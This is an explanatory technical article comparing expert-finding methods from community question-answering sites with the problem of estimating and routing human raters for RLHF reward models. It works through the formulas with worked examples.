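# Using Question-Routing and Expert-Finding Methods to Assign and Weight Human Raters of AI Outputs

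## Question routing and human feedback: the two tasks

On community question answering (CQA) sites, such as Quora, which covers any subject, and Stack Overflow, which covers programming, users post questions, answer each other's questions, vote on the answers and accept the best. Question routing, also called expert finding or expert recommendation, is the task of choosing which users should see or receive a new question. Researchers have studied it for about twenty years, mostly by inferring what people know from their past answers.

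Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. A rater sees two outputs and says which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and then uses those scores to train the chatbot. Raters differ in what they know and in how carefully they work, so the developer has to decide whose judgments to trust and who should judge which outputs. CQA sites have to make similar decisions about answerers. How much of their solution a developer can borrow depends on what the sites record about answerers and what the developer records about raters.

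### One question on a community site

Suppose a programmer's script keeps swapping the day and the month when it reads dates from a spreadsheet, and a web search doesn't help. The programmer can post the question on a community question answering (CQA) site, with a title, a description in ordinary sentences, and one or more topics. People usually turn to these sites after a failed search, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Approaches for Community Question Answering* (Srba and Bielikova, 2016), which reviews 265 articles on CQA. On Stack Overflow, a newcomer's draft may first go to human reviewers in an area called Staging Ground. Since March 2025, an assistant built on Google's Gemini has suggested improvements before the reviewers see the draft, according to Stack Overflow's *CEO update exploration and experimentation for bold evolution* (2025).

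Question routing directs a new question to users who can answer it. Srba and Bielikova call this phase "absolutely essential" because a question that suitable users never see may get a poor or late answer. On most sites, though, answerers browse the new questions and pick what they like. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey on Expert Recommendation in Community Question Answering*, found few sites with any effective routing and knew of only one service, Aardvark, that had put the idea into practice. A routing method would replace browsing with a short list of users, ranked by how likely each is to answer the question well.

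The case for doing so rests on the large number of questions and the small number of people who answer them. At its peak, Stack Overflow received around 150,000 questions a month, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow CEO Prashanth Chandrasekar on embracing AI*. In The Verge's *Stack Overflow users don’t trust AI. They’re using it anyway* (2025), Chandrasekar describes participation there with a "1-9-90 rule", in which one percent of users contribute heavily, nine percent contribute moderately, and the rest mostly read. Nobody pays the contributors, and the site bans answers written by AI.

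Say three people answer the question about dates. Other users comment and vote the answers up or down. The programmer tries the suggestions and accepts the one that fixes the script, and the site archives the thread, where the next person with swapped dates can find it. Routing therefore matters only for questions the archive doesn't already cover, as Wang and colleagues point out. Chatbots have further reduced the number of questions that need routing. Chandrasekar told The Verge that almost all of the drop in questions in early 2023 was in simple ones. If so, who answers matters most for the questions that remain.

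### One comparison in reward model training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One output is "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The rater's judgment consists only of a preference for the second output.

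Developers ask for comparisons because many qualities they want, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct example to imitate, and because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To build the reward model, they usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a component that produces one number, the score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. Training adjusts the model so that outputs raters preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected.

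The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. With a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ for rater $j$, it reads

$$P_j(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A scores one point higher and $\beta_j$ is 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. With the same gap, a careful rater with $\beta_j = 3$ would pick A 95% of the time, and a careless one with $\beta_j = 0.3$ only 57%. A rater with $\beta_j = 0$ picks at random, and one with a negative $\beta_j$ would usually pick the worse output.

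Only the relative values of $\beta$ are meaningful. Doubling every score and halving every $\beta_j$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The version that Liu and colleagues give as standard has no $\beta$ and no rater. The developer collects $n$ judgments, each consisting of a prompt $x_i$, a preferred output $y_{w,i}$ and a rejected output $y_{l,i}$, and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable:

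$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The index $i$ runs over comparisons, and nothing in the sum depends on who made them, so in effect the developer sets $\beta_j = 1$ for everybody. If the careful rater with $\beta_j = 3$ compares pairs that are almost tied, with a score gap of 0.1, they will pick the better output 57% of the time. The careless rater picks it exactly as often when the gap is a full point. Without the rater's identity, the data from these two cases look the same, and the reward model will learn the same small gap from both.

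In the last step the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version so that it does not learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the strength of this penalty. This $\beta$ is unrelated to how noisy a rater is, and Liu and colleagues avoid the clash by writing $\tau$ instead.) By this stage the only remaining effect of the rater's preference for the Ramaphosa answer is a slight change in the scores of many outputs, including answers to questions the rater never saw.

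### What each history holds about a person

Over a few years, an active answerer on Stack Overflow produces a body of written answers. Each has a subject, a vote count and sometimes an acceptance from the asker, who needed the answer to work. Wang and colleagues list badges, reputation scores, comments and links to outside profiles as further material that a routing method may use. Anyone can check the vote counts and reputation scores against the answers themselves.

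The answerer also chose all of those questions. Their choices show what interests them and, presumably, where they feel competent. But the history doesn't show how well they would answer questions on subjects they avoided, and a high average may be partly due to picking easy questions.

A rater's history contains much less information. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, and less when nearly everyone would choose the same way. Raters judge whatever pairs the project contains, including ones they are poorly equipped to judge, and usually nobody scores their choices. Each entry in the dataset in the formula above contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. A rater who had preferred the Zuma answer would have added an entry of the same form, with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

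The companies that supply raters to AI developers collect more than this in some jobs. Claru's *Full Stack Code Output Evaluator* describes work in which raters run the AI's code, pick the better of two outputs and justify the choice in writing. DataAnnotation's *We connect human brilliance with artificial intelligence* promises that "every annotation is reviewed", and Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community* offers to pay experts to check one another's work. So a supplier may know far more about a rater than the person fitting the reward model ever learns. But a review is still another opinion, whereas the programmer with the swapped dates could see whether the script ran.

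The two tasks also differ in the skill they involve. Voting is the closest CQA users come to making a comparison, since a voter reads other people's answers and says which are good. Routing research mostly looks at what people wrote. Writing good answers and recognising them probably go together, but a reader with excellent judgment who seldom writes would look like a novice by that measure. Stack Overflow also keeps a voting history, as Chandrasekar mentioned to The Verge.

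Votes have already served as training data for AI. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, trained reward models on Stack Overflow scores and used them to fine-tune GPT Neo 125M, a small language model. Stack Overflow sells continuous access to its public dataset for model training through a service called OverflowAPI. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, lists "feedback from the Stack Overflow community" among the things that will improve OpenAI's models. A vote total can replace a rater's choice, but it does not help distinguish good judges from bad ones because it combines many people's votes into one number.

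### Recruiting and screening raters in 2025–2026

TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that early in the AI boom, suppliers such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling. Laboratories screened such workers by general criteria. According to Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI selected raters for GPT-3 who often agreed with one another, with an agreement rate of 76%. Anthropic selected for writing skill, hypothesizing that good writers would also be good judges, and saw 63% agreement.

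Suppliers now compete for people with credentials. Mercor, a marketplace for their work, connects more than 30,000 professionals a week with AI companies and other businesses, according to Stripe, which handles its payments. A rival, Outlier, claims more than 700,000 experts and has advertised for mathematicians at up to $50 an hour. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026), published in January, describes an unusually close match between rater and task. Handshake AI wanted professors and postdoctoral researchers to check how well a model summarised and interpreted their own published papers.

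Entry checks for raters vary widely. Snorkel AI confirms identity and credentials through a background check. DataAnnotation says in *Coders* that programmers can earn upwards of $50 an hour, but it also warns applicants that "not everyone gets in". micro1, which published *AI Model Evaluator (LLM & Agent Systems)*, has an AI recruiter that has conducted over a million interviews. OpenTrain AI has asked for a year of annotation experience, an identity check and a six-question test for work fact-checking and correcting chatbot conversations. Some raters take no test. ChatGPT occasionally shows ordinary users two answers and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that the replies train later reward models.

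Once raters are working, suppliers can check them against one another. Respondent's *Managed services* advertises attention checks, agreement between raters and fraud prevention. Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree, because two people choosing at random between two outputs would match half the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone gives 50%, the 76% and 63% in Lodoen and Orchard's account correspond to kappas of about 0.52 and 0.26. Clear scoring rules can raise agreement. In Claru's *AI Prompt Quality Rater* (2026), a job posting from August, raters score batches of 20 to 50 prompts and responses against a structured rubric and briefly justify the less obvious scores. But a detailed rubric can increase agreement without making the scores correct.

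Suppliers mostly match people to projects. Snorkel AI's experts browse projects in their field and apply, and Claru asks for at least four years of professional full-stack development from people who evaluate full-stack code. A chemist who joins a chemistry project then judges whatever it contains, organic or inorganic. Question routing instead picks people for each question.

Human raters also do only part of the judging. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) names two popular substitutes that scale better than people: AI models that assess outputs, and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. There seems to be no public figure for the share of feedback that now comes from AI judges. The demand for specialists suggests that developers reserve human raters for the material these substitutes handle worst, though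 the suppliers' advertisements alone are not enough to establish that.

Gehrmann also ran a small experiment in which several AI judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its source article. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters of the same kind of material agreed with one another 73% of the time. Yet the AI judges matched the human verdicts on only about 70 to 74% of items, about as often as people matched each other. Gehrmann's explanation is that the two models respond to similar features of the text. High agreement can therefore reflect shared habits, which is a problem for any method that uses agreement to find reliable raters, human or AI.

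### Estimating, weighting, routing

A developer that keeps records on its raters can use them to estimate skill, weight judgments and route comparisons. Estimating means working out from a person's history how well they answer or judge, overall or by subject, which in the notation above means assigning a value to $\beta_j$. Weighting means counting some judgments more than others when fitting the reward model, after the judgments have been collected. Routing happens earlier and means choosing who sees each comparison.

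Weighting and routing both depend on the estimates, so a wrong estimate makes both worse. Routing also affects the data that later estimates will use. If a developer sends most comparisons to the raters it already trusts, it will learn very little about the others.

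## Estimating an answerer's expertise from past answers

Researchers have scored answerers' expertise from their histories, using methods ranging from simple counts to neural networks. The more complex methods usually predict better, though often by less than one might expect.

### Counts and acceptance rates

The easiest score to compute is the number of answers a person has posted. Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic (2007), in *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*, reasoned that people who answer many questions on a topic usually know it well, while people who ask many questions usually don't. Their z-score combines the two signs. For a user with $a$ answers and $q$ questions,

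$$z = \frac{a-q}{\sqrt{a+q}}.$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the user's answer count exceeds the count expected from someone who flips a coin before each post to decide whether to ask or answer. With 80 answers and 20 questions, $z$ is 6, but with 8 answers and 2 questions it is 1.9, so the score grows with activity even when the mix of posts stays the same.

Unlike these two measures, the acceptance rate, which is the share of a person's answers that askers accepted, depends on the quality of the answers. But a user with one answer and one acceptance has a perfect rate, so some versions pull the rates of people with few answers toward the average. Other methods combine the rate with a count. *Leveraging Topic Specificity and Social Relationships for Expert Finding* (2024) defines an expert as a user who has a minimum number of accepted answers and an acceptance rate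 above the average for users who meet that minimum.

### Links from askers to answerers

Counting gives a person the same credit for helping a beginner as for helping an expert. Link analysis tries to correct this. Its input is a graph in which every user is a node and an arrow runs from each asker to each person who answered them. Zhang and colleagues adapted PageRank, the algorithm that made Google's name by ranking web pages, and called the result ExpertiseRank. If user $A$ has helped users $U_1, \dots, U_n$, then

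$$ER(A) = (1-d) + d\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{ER(U_i)}{C(U_i)},$$

where $C(U_i)$ is the number of people who have helped $U_i$, and $d$ sets how much of the score comes from links. They used $d = 0.85$. A computer applies the formula to everybody repeatedly until the scores settle.

Suppose B answers a beginner's question, and C answers a question from B. The beginner has helped nobody and scores 0.15. B scores $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.28$, and C scores about 0.39. B and C have each helped one person, but C scores higher because the person C helped could answer questions too.

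HITS, another algorithm for web pages, gives each user a hub score and an authority score. Users have a high hub score if experts have answered their questions, and a high authority score if they have answered questions from users with high hub scores. The authority score is the estimate of expertise.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on the Java Forum, a help site for the Java programming language with 13,739 users in its network. Two Java experts from outside the research team read the posts of 135 users and rated each user on a five-level scale. The researchers kept the 124 users on whom the experts more or less agreed. Every algorithm's ranking of these users agreed fairly well with the experts' ratings, but ExpertiseRank did no better than the simpler measures, and the z-scores did slightly better.

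Knowing whom an answerer had helped added little, apparently because the forum's best answerers helped anybody who asked. Zhang and colleagues checked this with simulated communities. When simulated users preferred to help people slightly less expert than themselves, ExpertiseRank and the z-score performed best and HITS worst. Beginners ask the most questions, and in that community users of middling skill answered them, so HITS wrongly ranked those users as the top experts. A site's operators would need to know how members choose whom to help before choosing among these algorithms.

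### The competition model

An acceptance rate shows how often a person's answers were chosen as best, but not whose answers they beat. Liu, Song and Lin (2011) built their method on this information in *Competition-based User Expertise Score Estimation*. They assume that the person who gave the best answer probably has more expertise than the other answerers and the asker, who couldn't solve the problem.

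Each thread then becomes a set of two-player games, all won by the best answerer. If $a$ is the asker, $b$ the best answerer and $S$ the set of other answerers, the results are

$$R = \{a \prec b\} \cup \{s \prec b : s \in S\},$$

where $i \prec j$ means that $j$ beat $i$. The other answerers don't play one another, because the asker's choice gives no order among them. The input to the model is the list of results from every thread in a category, such as travel or the internet, and the output is one score per user.

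To get from results to scores, Liu, Song and Lin first used TrueSkill, a rating system for online games. TrueSkill describes a player's skill by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how unsure the estimate is. Suppose player $W$ beats player $L$. For games without draws, let

$$c^2 = 2s^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_L}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

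where $s$ is a constant for how much a player's performance varies between games, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The new means are

$$\mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v,$$

and each player's variance $\sigma^2$ shrinks by the factor $1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,v(v+t)$. When the favourite wins, $v$ is small and little changes. When the weaker player wins, $v$ is large. Players with a large $\sigma$ also move further. If a newcomer with a mean of 25 and a $\sigma$ of 8.33 beats a veteran with a mean of 30 and a $\sigma$ of 1.25, the newcomer jumps to about 33 while the veteran slips only to about 29.8.

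If the programmer and the three answerers in the thread about swapped dates are all new to the site, TrueSkill starts each of them at a mean of 25 and a $\sigma$ of 8.33, with $s = 4.17$. The programmer accepts the third answer, so its author wins three games.

The third answerer and the programmer start their game with the same mean, so $t = 0$ and $v = 0.80$. The third answerer's mean rises by 4.2 points to 29.2, and the programmer's falls to 20.8. The third answerer is now the favourite against the first, so $v$ drops to 0.60. The win raises the third answerer's mean by 2.5 points to 31.7, and the first answerer's falls to 21.7. Beating the second answerer adds only 1.7 points.

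| User | Games | Mean $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $\mu - 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone at the start | none | 25.0 | 8.33 | 0.0 |
| Third answerer | won 3 | 33.4 | 6.01 | 15.3 |
| Second answerer | lost 1 | 22.2 | 7.28 | 0.4 |
| First answerer | lost 1 | 21.7 | 7.23 | 0.0 |
| Programmer (asker) | lost 1 | 20.8 | 7.19 | −0.8 |

Liu, Song and Lin ranked users by the last column, which is high only when a user's estimated skill is high and the estimate is fairly certain. A single loss hardly changes it, because the mean and the uncertainty both fall. The three losers each lost one game to the same person, and their scores differ only because of the order in which I processed the games.

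Their second version avoids this by fitting all the results at once with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes. It looks for one score $w_i$ per user that solves

$$\min \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 + C\sum_k \xi_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{\text{winner}(k)} - w_{\text{loser}(k)} \ge 1 - \xi_k, \;\; \xi_k \ge 0.$$

Every winner should outscore the loser by at least one point, and $\xi_k$ is the shortfall in game $k$, with a penalty of $C$ per point. In the thread about dates, with $C = 1$, the third answerer scores 0.75 and the other three people score −0.25 each.

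The competition model explains wins by differences between people's hidden scores. The Bradley–Terry model uses similar arithmetic for human feedback, but its scores belong to the outputs that raters compare. In a CQA thread, the asker does the rater's job by picking one of the answers. The competition model enters the asker as a loser and doesn't estimate whether they chose well. A developer who ran it on a set of comparisons would get scores for the systems that wrote the outputs but none for the raters.

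Both assumptions behind the model hold only on average. On a site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, the answerer had more reputation than the asker in 75.3% of 20,337 accepted questions, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). This is a lenient check, because people earn reputation largely by answering. Four hired assessors graded the quality of answers in the data that Liu, Song and Lin used. Only 30 of the 1,500 answers that askers picked as best fell in the bottom four of nine grades. But askers had not picked 703 of the 1,301 answers with the top grade, so a "loser" has often written an excellent answer.

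### Predicting the best answerer

Sites have no list of their true experts, so researchers usually test expertise scores on held-out questions. They compute everyone's score from the other questions, then check whether the highest-scoring person who answered each held-out question wrote the best answer. Liu, Song and Lin did this with about 3.1 million questions from the Japanese version of Yahoo! Answers, holding out 1,500. The held-out questions had about five answers each, so picking an answerer at random would be right at least a fifth of the time.

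| Score | Best answerer ranked first, users with 50 or more answers | Best answerer ranked first, all users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 29.5% | 26.3% |
| Number of best answers | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| PageRank, links to best answerers only | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| Best-answer rate | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| Best-answer rate, pulled toward the average | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| TrueSkill | 43.5% | 38.2% |
| SVM | 45.2% | 38.4% |

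Replacing a count with a rate accounts for most of the improvement. The competition model adds a little for active users, and when Liu, Song and Lin scored the rankings by the assessors' grades, the SVM's lead over the rates was statistically significant. With all users included, the adjusted rate did as well or better. The SVM was clearly ahead only among users with more than about 20 answers, presumably because users with fewer answers had played too few games.

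The scores are much weaker at ordering any two answerers. Liu, Song and Lin used the answerers' scores to predict which answer had the higher grade in 9,417 pairs of answers to the same question. The SVM was right 45% of the time. This figure is low partly because a pair with equal grades nearly always counts as an error. If ties were as common within threads as across the whole test set, about 18% of pairs would tie and guessing would be right about 41% of the time. A gain of about four points over guessing is small for a method that draws on millions of threads. Predictions improved as the gap between the two scores widened, so a site could reasonably act on large differences and ignore small ones.

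### A separate score for each subject

A Java expert may be a novice in MATLAB, so Liu, Song and Lin scored users separately in each of the site's 14 categories. *CQARank* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2013) instead learned the subjects from the posts. Its Topic Expertise Model takes the words, tags and votes of every post and assumes that each post has a hidden topic, which determines the likely words and tags, and a hidden expertise level, which determines how many votes are likely. Fitting starts with random topics and levels and revises them post by post, over 500 rounds, toward values that make the observed posts probable.

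On Stack Overflow data they used 15 topics and ten levels, whose average votes ranged from 0.40 to 40.17. The expertise of user $u$ in topic $z$ is

$$E(u,z) = \sum_{e} \varphi_{z,u,e}\,\mu_e,$$

where $\varphi_{z,u,e}$ is the estimated share of the user's posts on that topic that belong to level $e$, and $\mu_e$ is the average vote at that level. If 70% of someone's Java posts belong to a level that averages 10.42 votes and 30% to one that averages 2.38, their Java score is about 8.0. If all their database posts belong to the lowest level, their database score is 0.40.

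CQARank then runs a version of PageRank for each topic:

$$R_z(u) = d\sum_{j \to u} R_z(j)\,M_z(j,u) + (1-d)\,\theta_{u,z}\,E(u,z).$$

Here $M_z(j,u)$ is the share of $j$'s outgoing links that lead to $u$, weighted toward links between users with similar interest in topic $z$, and $\theta_{u,z}$ is the share of $u$'s posts on that topic. If a user has never posted on a topic, the model assigns equal probability to each of the ten expertise levels, which gives the user an expertise of about 7.1, nearly as high as the Java programmer's. Multiplying by $\theta_{u,z}$, which is tiny for such users, removes most of this unsupported score.

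The best value of $d$ was 0.2, so the votes count for much more than the links. Yang, Qiu and colleagues trained the model on three months of posts by 663 users with at least 80 posts each, then ranked the people who answered 1,173 later questions. They scored each ranking by the votes that the top-ranked person's answer received, where 1 means that this answer had the most votes in every thread. CQARank scored 0.586, compared with 0.576 without the links, 0.549 for a count of best answers and 0.508 for plain PageRank. But the correlation between CQARank's full ordering and the ordering by votes was only 0.17 (Kendall's measure, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.09 for a count of best answers. So separate scores help, but they leave most of the ordering unexplained even for such active users.

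### Matrix factorization and text encoders

Matrix factorization starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each question or topic, in which most cells are empty. It looks for a short list of numbers $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each column whose product comes close to the known cells $r_{ui}$:

$$\min_{p,q} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \big(r_{ui} - p_u^{\top} q_i\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2\big).$$

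The last term keeps the numbers small to avoid overfitting the table. The products then fill the empty cells, assuming that people who answered the same questions before will probably be similar in future too.

The meaning of a filled cell depends on the data in the table. In *Topic Community Based Temporal Expertise for Question Routing* (2022), the cells hold each user's activity on a topic, discounted over time and limited to answers with a positive score, and the products serve as estimates of expertise. *Expert Finding in Community Question Answering* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reviews a contest run by Toutiao, a Chinese content platform, in which the cells recorded whether a user answered or ignored a question after receiving a notification. Factorization beat the neural networks that contestants tried, but its output was the chance that a person would answer, which measures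 willingness and not whether the answer would be correct.

Neural text encoders work from the wording of the questions. *PEPT* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with BERT, an older language model from Google. For each candidate, the input is the new question's title, the titles of questions the candidate has answered, the votes for those answers, and a list of numbers specific to the candidate. *PEPT* first trains the model to predict the words of a hidden title from the rest of the candidate's history, and to predict the votes the candidate would get. It then trains the model to estimate the probability that the candidate will write the accepted answer.

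Peng and colleagues tested the model on six Stack Exchange sites, with 20 candidates per question. On the English, geographic information systems and code review sites, it ranked the right person first for 33% to 36% of questions, compared with 32% to 35% for a competing BERT-based model, 18% to 23% for an early neural method and 5% expected by chance.

These percentages aren't comparable with those from Yahoo! Answers, where every candidate had answered the question. Here most of the 20 candidates had not, so a model could do well just by recognising who would be interested. Consistent with this, on the two sites where Peng and colleagues removed parts of the training, dropping the task meant to capture interest reduced performance more than dropping the votes.

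### Activity mistaken for expertise

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2014), in *Sparrows and Owls*, argue that the usual expertise scores pick out active users. They call users with ten or more answers on a topic "sparrows" and users who give good answers "owls". In one Stack Overflow thread about pitfalls for C# programmers moving to C++, sparrows wrote 13 of the 14 answers, but the top-ranked answer came from a user who had answered only two C# questions.

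Their alternative, Mean Expertise Contribution (MEC), averages over the set $Q_{u,t}$ of questions on topic $t$ that user $u$ has answered:

$$MEC_{u,t} = \frac{1}{|Q_{u,t}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{u,t}} \frac{1}{\text{rank}(u,q)}\cdot\frac{D(q)}{D_t^{\text{avg}}}.$$

The rank is the answer's position by votes, $D(q)$ is the number of answers the question received, and $D_t^{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of answers per question in the topic, which is 2.27 for C#. Suppose a user came first among four answers, came second among four, and once gave the only answer. The three terms are 1.76, 0.88 and 0.44, and the MEC is their mean, 1.03. Owls are users with an MEC of at least 1.

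Yang, Tao and colleagues found that 11,910 of about 117,000 people who had answered C# questions were owls, or about 10%. They then looked at the top tenth of sparrows by three common measures. Owls made up 9.9% of those with the most answers, 10.2% of those with the highest z-scores and 21.9% of those with the highest reputation. Ranking at the top by number of answers or z-score therefore made a person no more likely to be an owl. Owls also answered questions that were more popular and took longer to resolve, and the longer times suggest harder problems.

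The contrast is probably too sharp, because MEC also has weaknesses. A person whose only answer came first among three scores 1.32 and counts as an owl. Someone with hundreds of answers can't reach 1 through one lucky result, so the measure favours people with short histories. MEC also uses the number of answers as a proxy for difficulty, so someone who solves a problem that nobody else can solve gets 0.44, the lowest possible score for a top answer. On the Java Forum, measures of activity agreed fairly well with ratings by experts who had read the posts. Activity seems to be a real but crude sign of expertise, and it is least useful for distinguishing between very active people.

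Reputation has a similar problem. In 2017, Stack Overflow gave users 10 points for each upvote on an answer, 15 for an accepted answer and 5 for each upvote on a question. Wang, German and colleagues (2021), in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, used data from that year to trace the points of 93,053 users with at least 1,000 each. They found that 13.8% had earned most of their points by asking questions. For the median user, a single answer had brought in 12% of all points and the top five answers 29%, while 35% of answers had earned nothing. (IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023) misreports the 12% as the share of users who owed their reputation to one answer.)

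In one extreme case, a single answer with 84 upvotes supplied 72% of a user's 1,156 points. Wang, German and colleagues propose a v-index, the largest number $v$ for which a person has $v$ answers with at least $v$ upvotes each. One popular answer on its own gives a v-index of only 1. A high v-index still requires many answers, so the index corrects more for a lucky hit than for how often a person answers.

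Differences in activity can also look like differences in expertise between groups. Earlier studies found that men on Stack Overflow have about twice the reputation of women. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, inferred gender from usernames and countries and used language models to judge the answers. They found no significant difference in answer quality and traced the gap mainly to how much people posted. The models agreed with the askers' choices only 47% to 68% of the time, so the evidence on quality is rough. Even so, a site that routed questions by reputation would favour men because they post more.

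The same influences can affect tests of expertise scores. *Analyzing bias in CQA-based expert finding test sets* (2014) reports that votes depend partly on when an answer appeared and how the site displayed it. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a study in which an accepted answer went on to attract more votes than rivals that had scored as well or better. Amendola and colleagues cite another, in which voters favoured answers from users with high reputations, regardless of quality. If voters can see a person's reputation, a score based on reputation will predict votes even where it doesn't reflect the answer's quality.

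### The questions people choose

Pal and Konstan (2010), in *Expert identification in community question answering*, used the term "question selection bias" for how answerers choose questions. They found that experts prefer questions where they are more likely to make a valuable contribution, such as those that still lack a good answer.

Suppose two programmers are equally skilled, and askers would accept 80% of their answers to simple questions and 30% of their answers to hard ones. One answers 90 simple questions and 10 hard ones, and has an acceptance rate of 75%. The other answers 10 simple questions and 90 hard ones, and has a rate of 35%. The gap comes entirely from which questions they chose to answer. Routing requires an estimate of how often a person would succeed on questions the site sent them, but the record shows how often they succeeded on questions they chose themselves.

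The competition model removes part of this bias, because it compares people on the same question and TrueSkill raises a person's score only slightly for beating weak opponents. But the model has no results for people who didn't take part in a thread, such as a specialist who would have written the best answer but was busy that day.

The questions people choose to answer are also evidence of their expertise. Pal, Harper and Konstan (2012), in *Exploring question selection bias to identify experts and potential experts*, found that experts differ considerably from ordinary users in what they choose to answer. A model of these preferences identified experts more accurately than several existing methods, and combining it with standard measures improved the predictions further. Raters who judge whatever comes next in a queue don't provide this evidence, because they don't choose what to judge.

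In *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025), Stack Overflow users with more past answers involving a given skill tended to receive more upvotes on new answers that required it. But users look at the existing answers before deciding whether to add their own, which makes the posted answers a "highly selected" sample. The result therefore applies to questions that users chose to answer, and their success rate could be lower on questions that a routing system chose for them.

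## Estimating a rater's reliability without known right answers

Expertise scores on CQA sites are based on votes and acceptances, which a rater's judgments usually don't receive. But if a second rater has judged the same comparison, the developer can see whether the two made the same choice. Raters who are usually right agree more often than chance, because only one of the two choices is right. With enough of these agreements and disagreements, the developer can estimate how often each rater is right without knowing any of the right answers.

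The simplest methods need overlap, meaning comparisons that two or more raters have judged. Later methods replace the second rater with a model's prediction.

### Agreement among two and three raters

Let one rater be right with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. A comparison has only two possible choices, so the raters agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

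$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The agreement between two raters depends on how far each one's accuracy is from $\tfrac12$, the accuracy of a guess. Someone who guesses will agree with any other rater half the time, whether that rater is excellent or terrible.

A single agreement rate can't separate the two accuracies. Agreement of 0.66 fits raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, but it also fits two raters at 0.78, or a perfect rater paired with one at 0.66. A third rater solves this by supplying three agreement rates for three unknowns. Write $a_{ij}$ for the agreement between raters $i$ and $j$, and $d_i = p_i - \tfrac12$ for rater $i$'s distance from chance. Then

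$$a_{12}-\tfrac12 = 2d_1d_2, \qquad a_{13}-\tfrac12 = 2d_1d_3, \qquad a_{23}-\tfrac12 = 2d_2d_3.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves $2d_1^2$ on the right, so

$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\left(a_{12}-\tfrac12\right)\left(a_{13}-\tfrac12\right)}{2\left(a_{23}-\tfrac12\right)}}.$$

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives the same formula in terms of error rates. Suppose three raters have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The developer observes only their agreement rates, which are 0.66 for the first and second raters, 0.58 for the first and third, and 0.54 for the second and third. For the first rater, the expression under the root is $0.16 \times 0.08 / (2 \times 0.04) = 0.16$. Adding its root, 0.4, to 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two.

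The square root also has a negative solution. Raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that each rater does better than chance. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) first estimates how far each worker is from chance and then determines whether the worker is above or below it, while the error analysis in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) assumes that these directions are already correct. The formula also fails if one of the three raters guesses. Two of the agreement rates are then exactly one half, and the calculation for either of the other raters becomes zero divided by zero.

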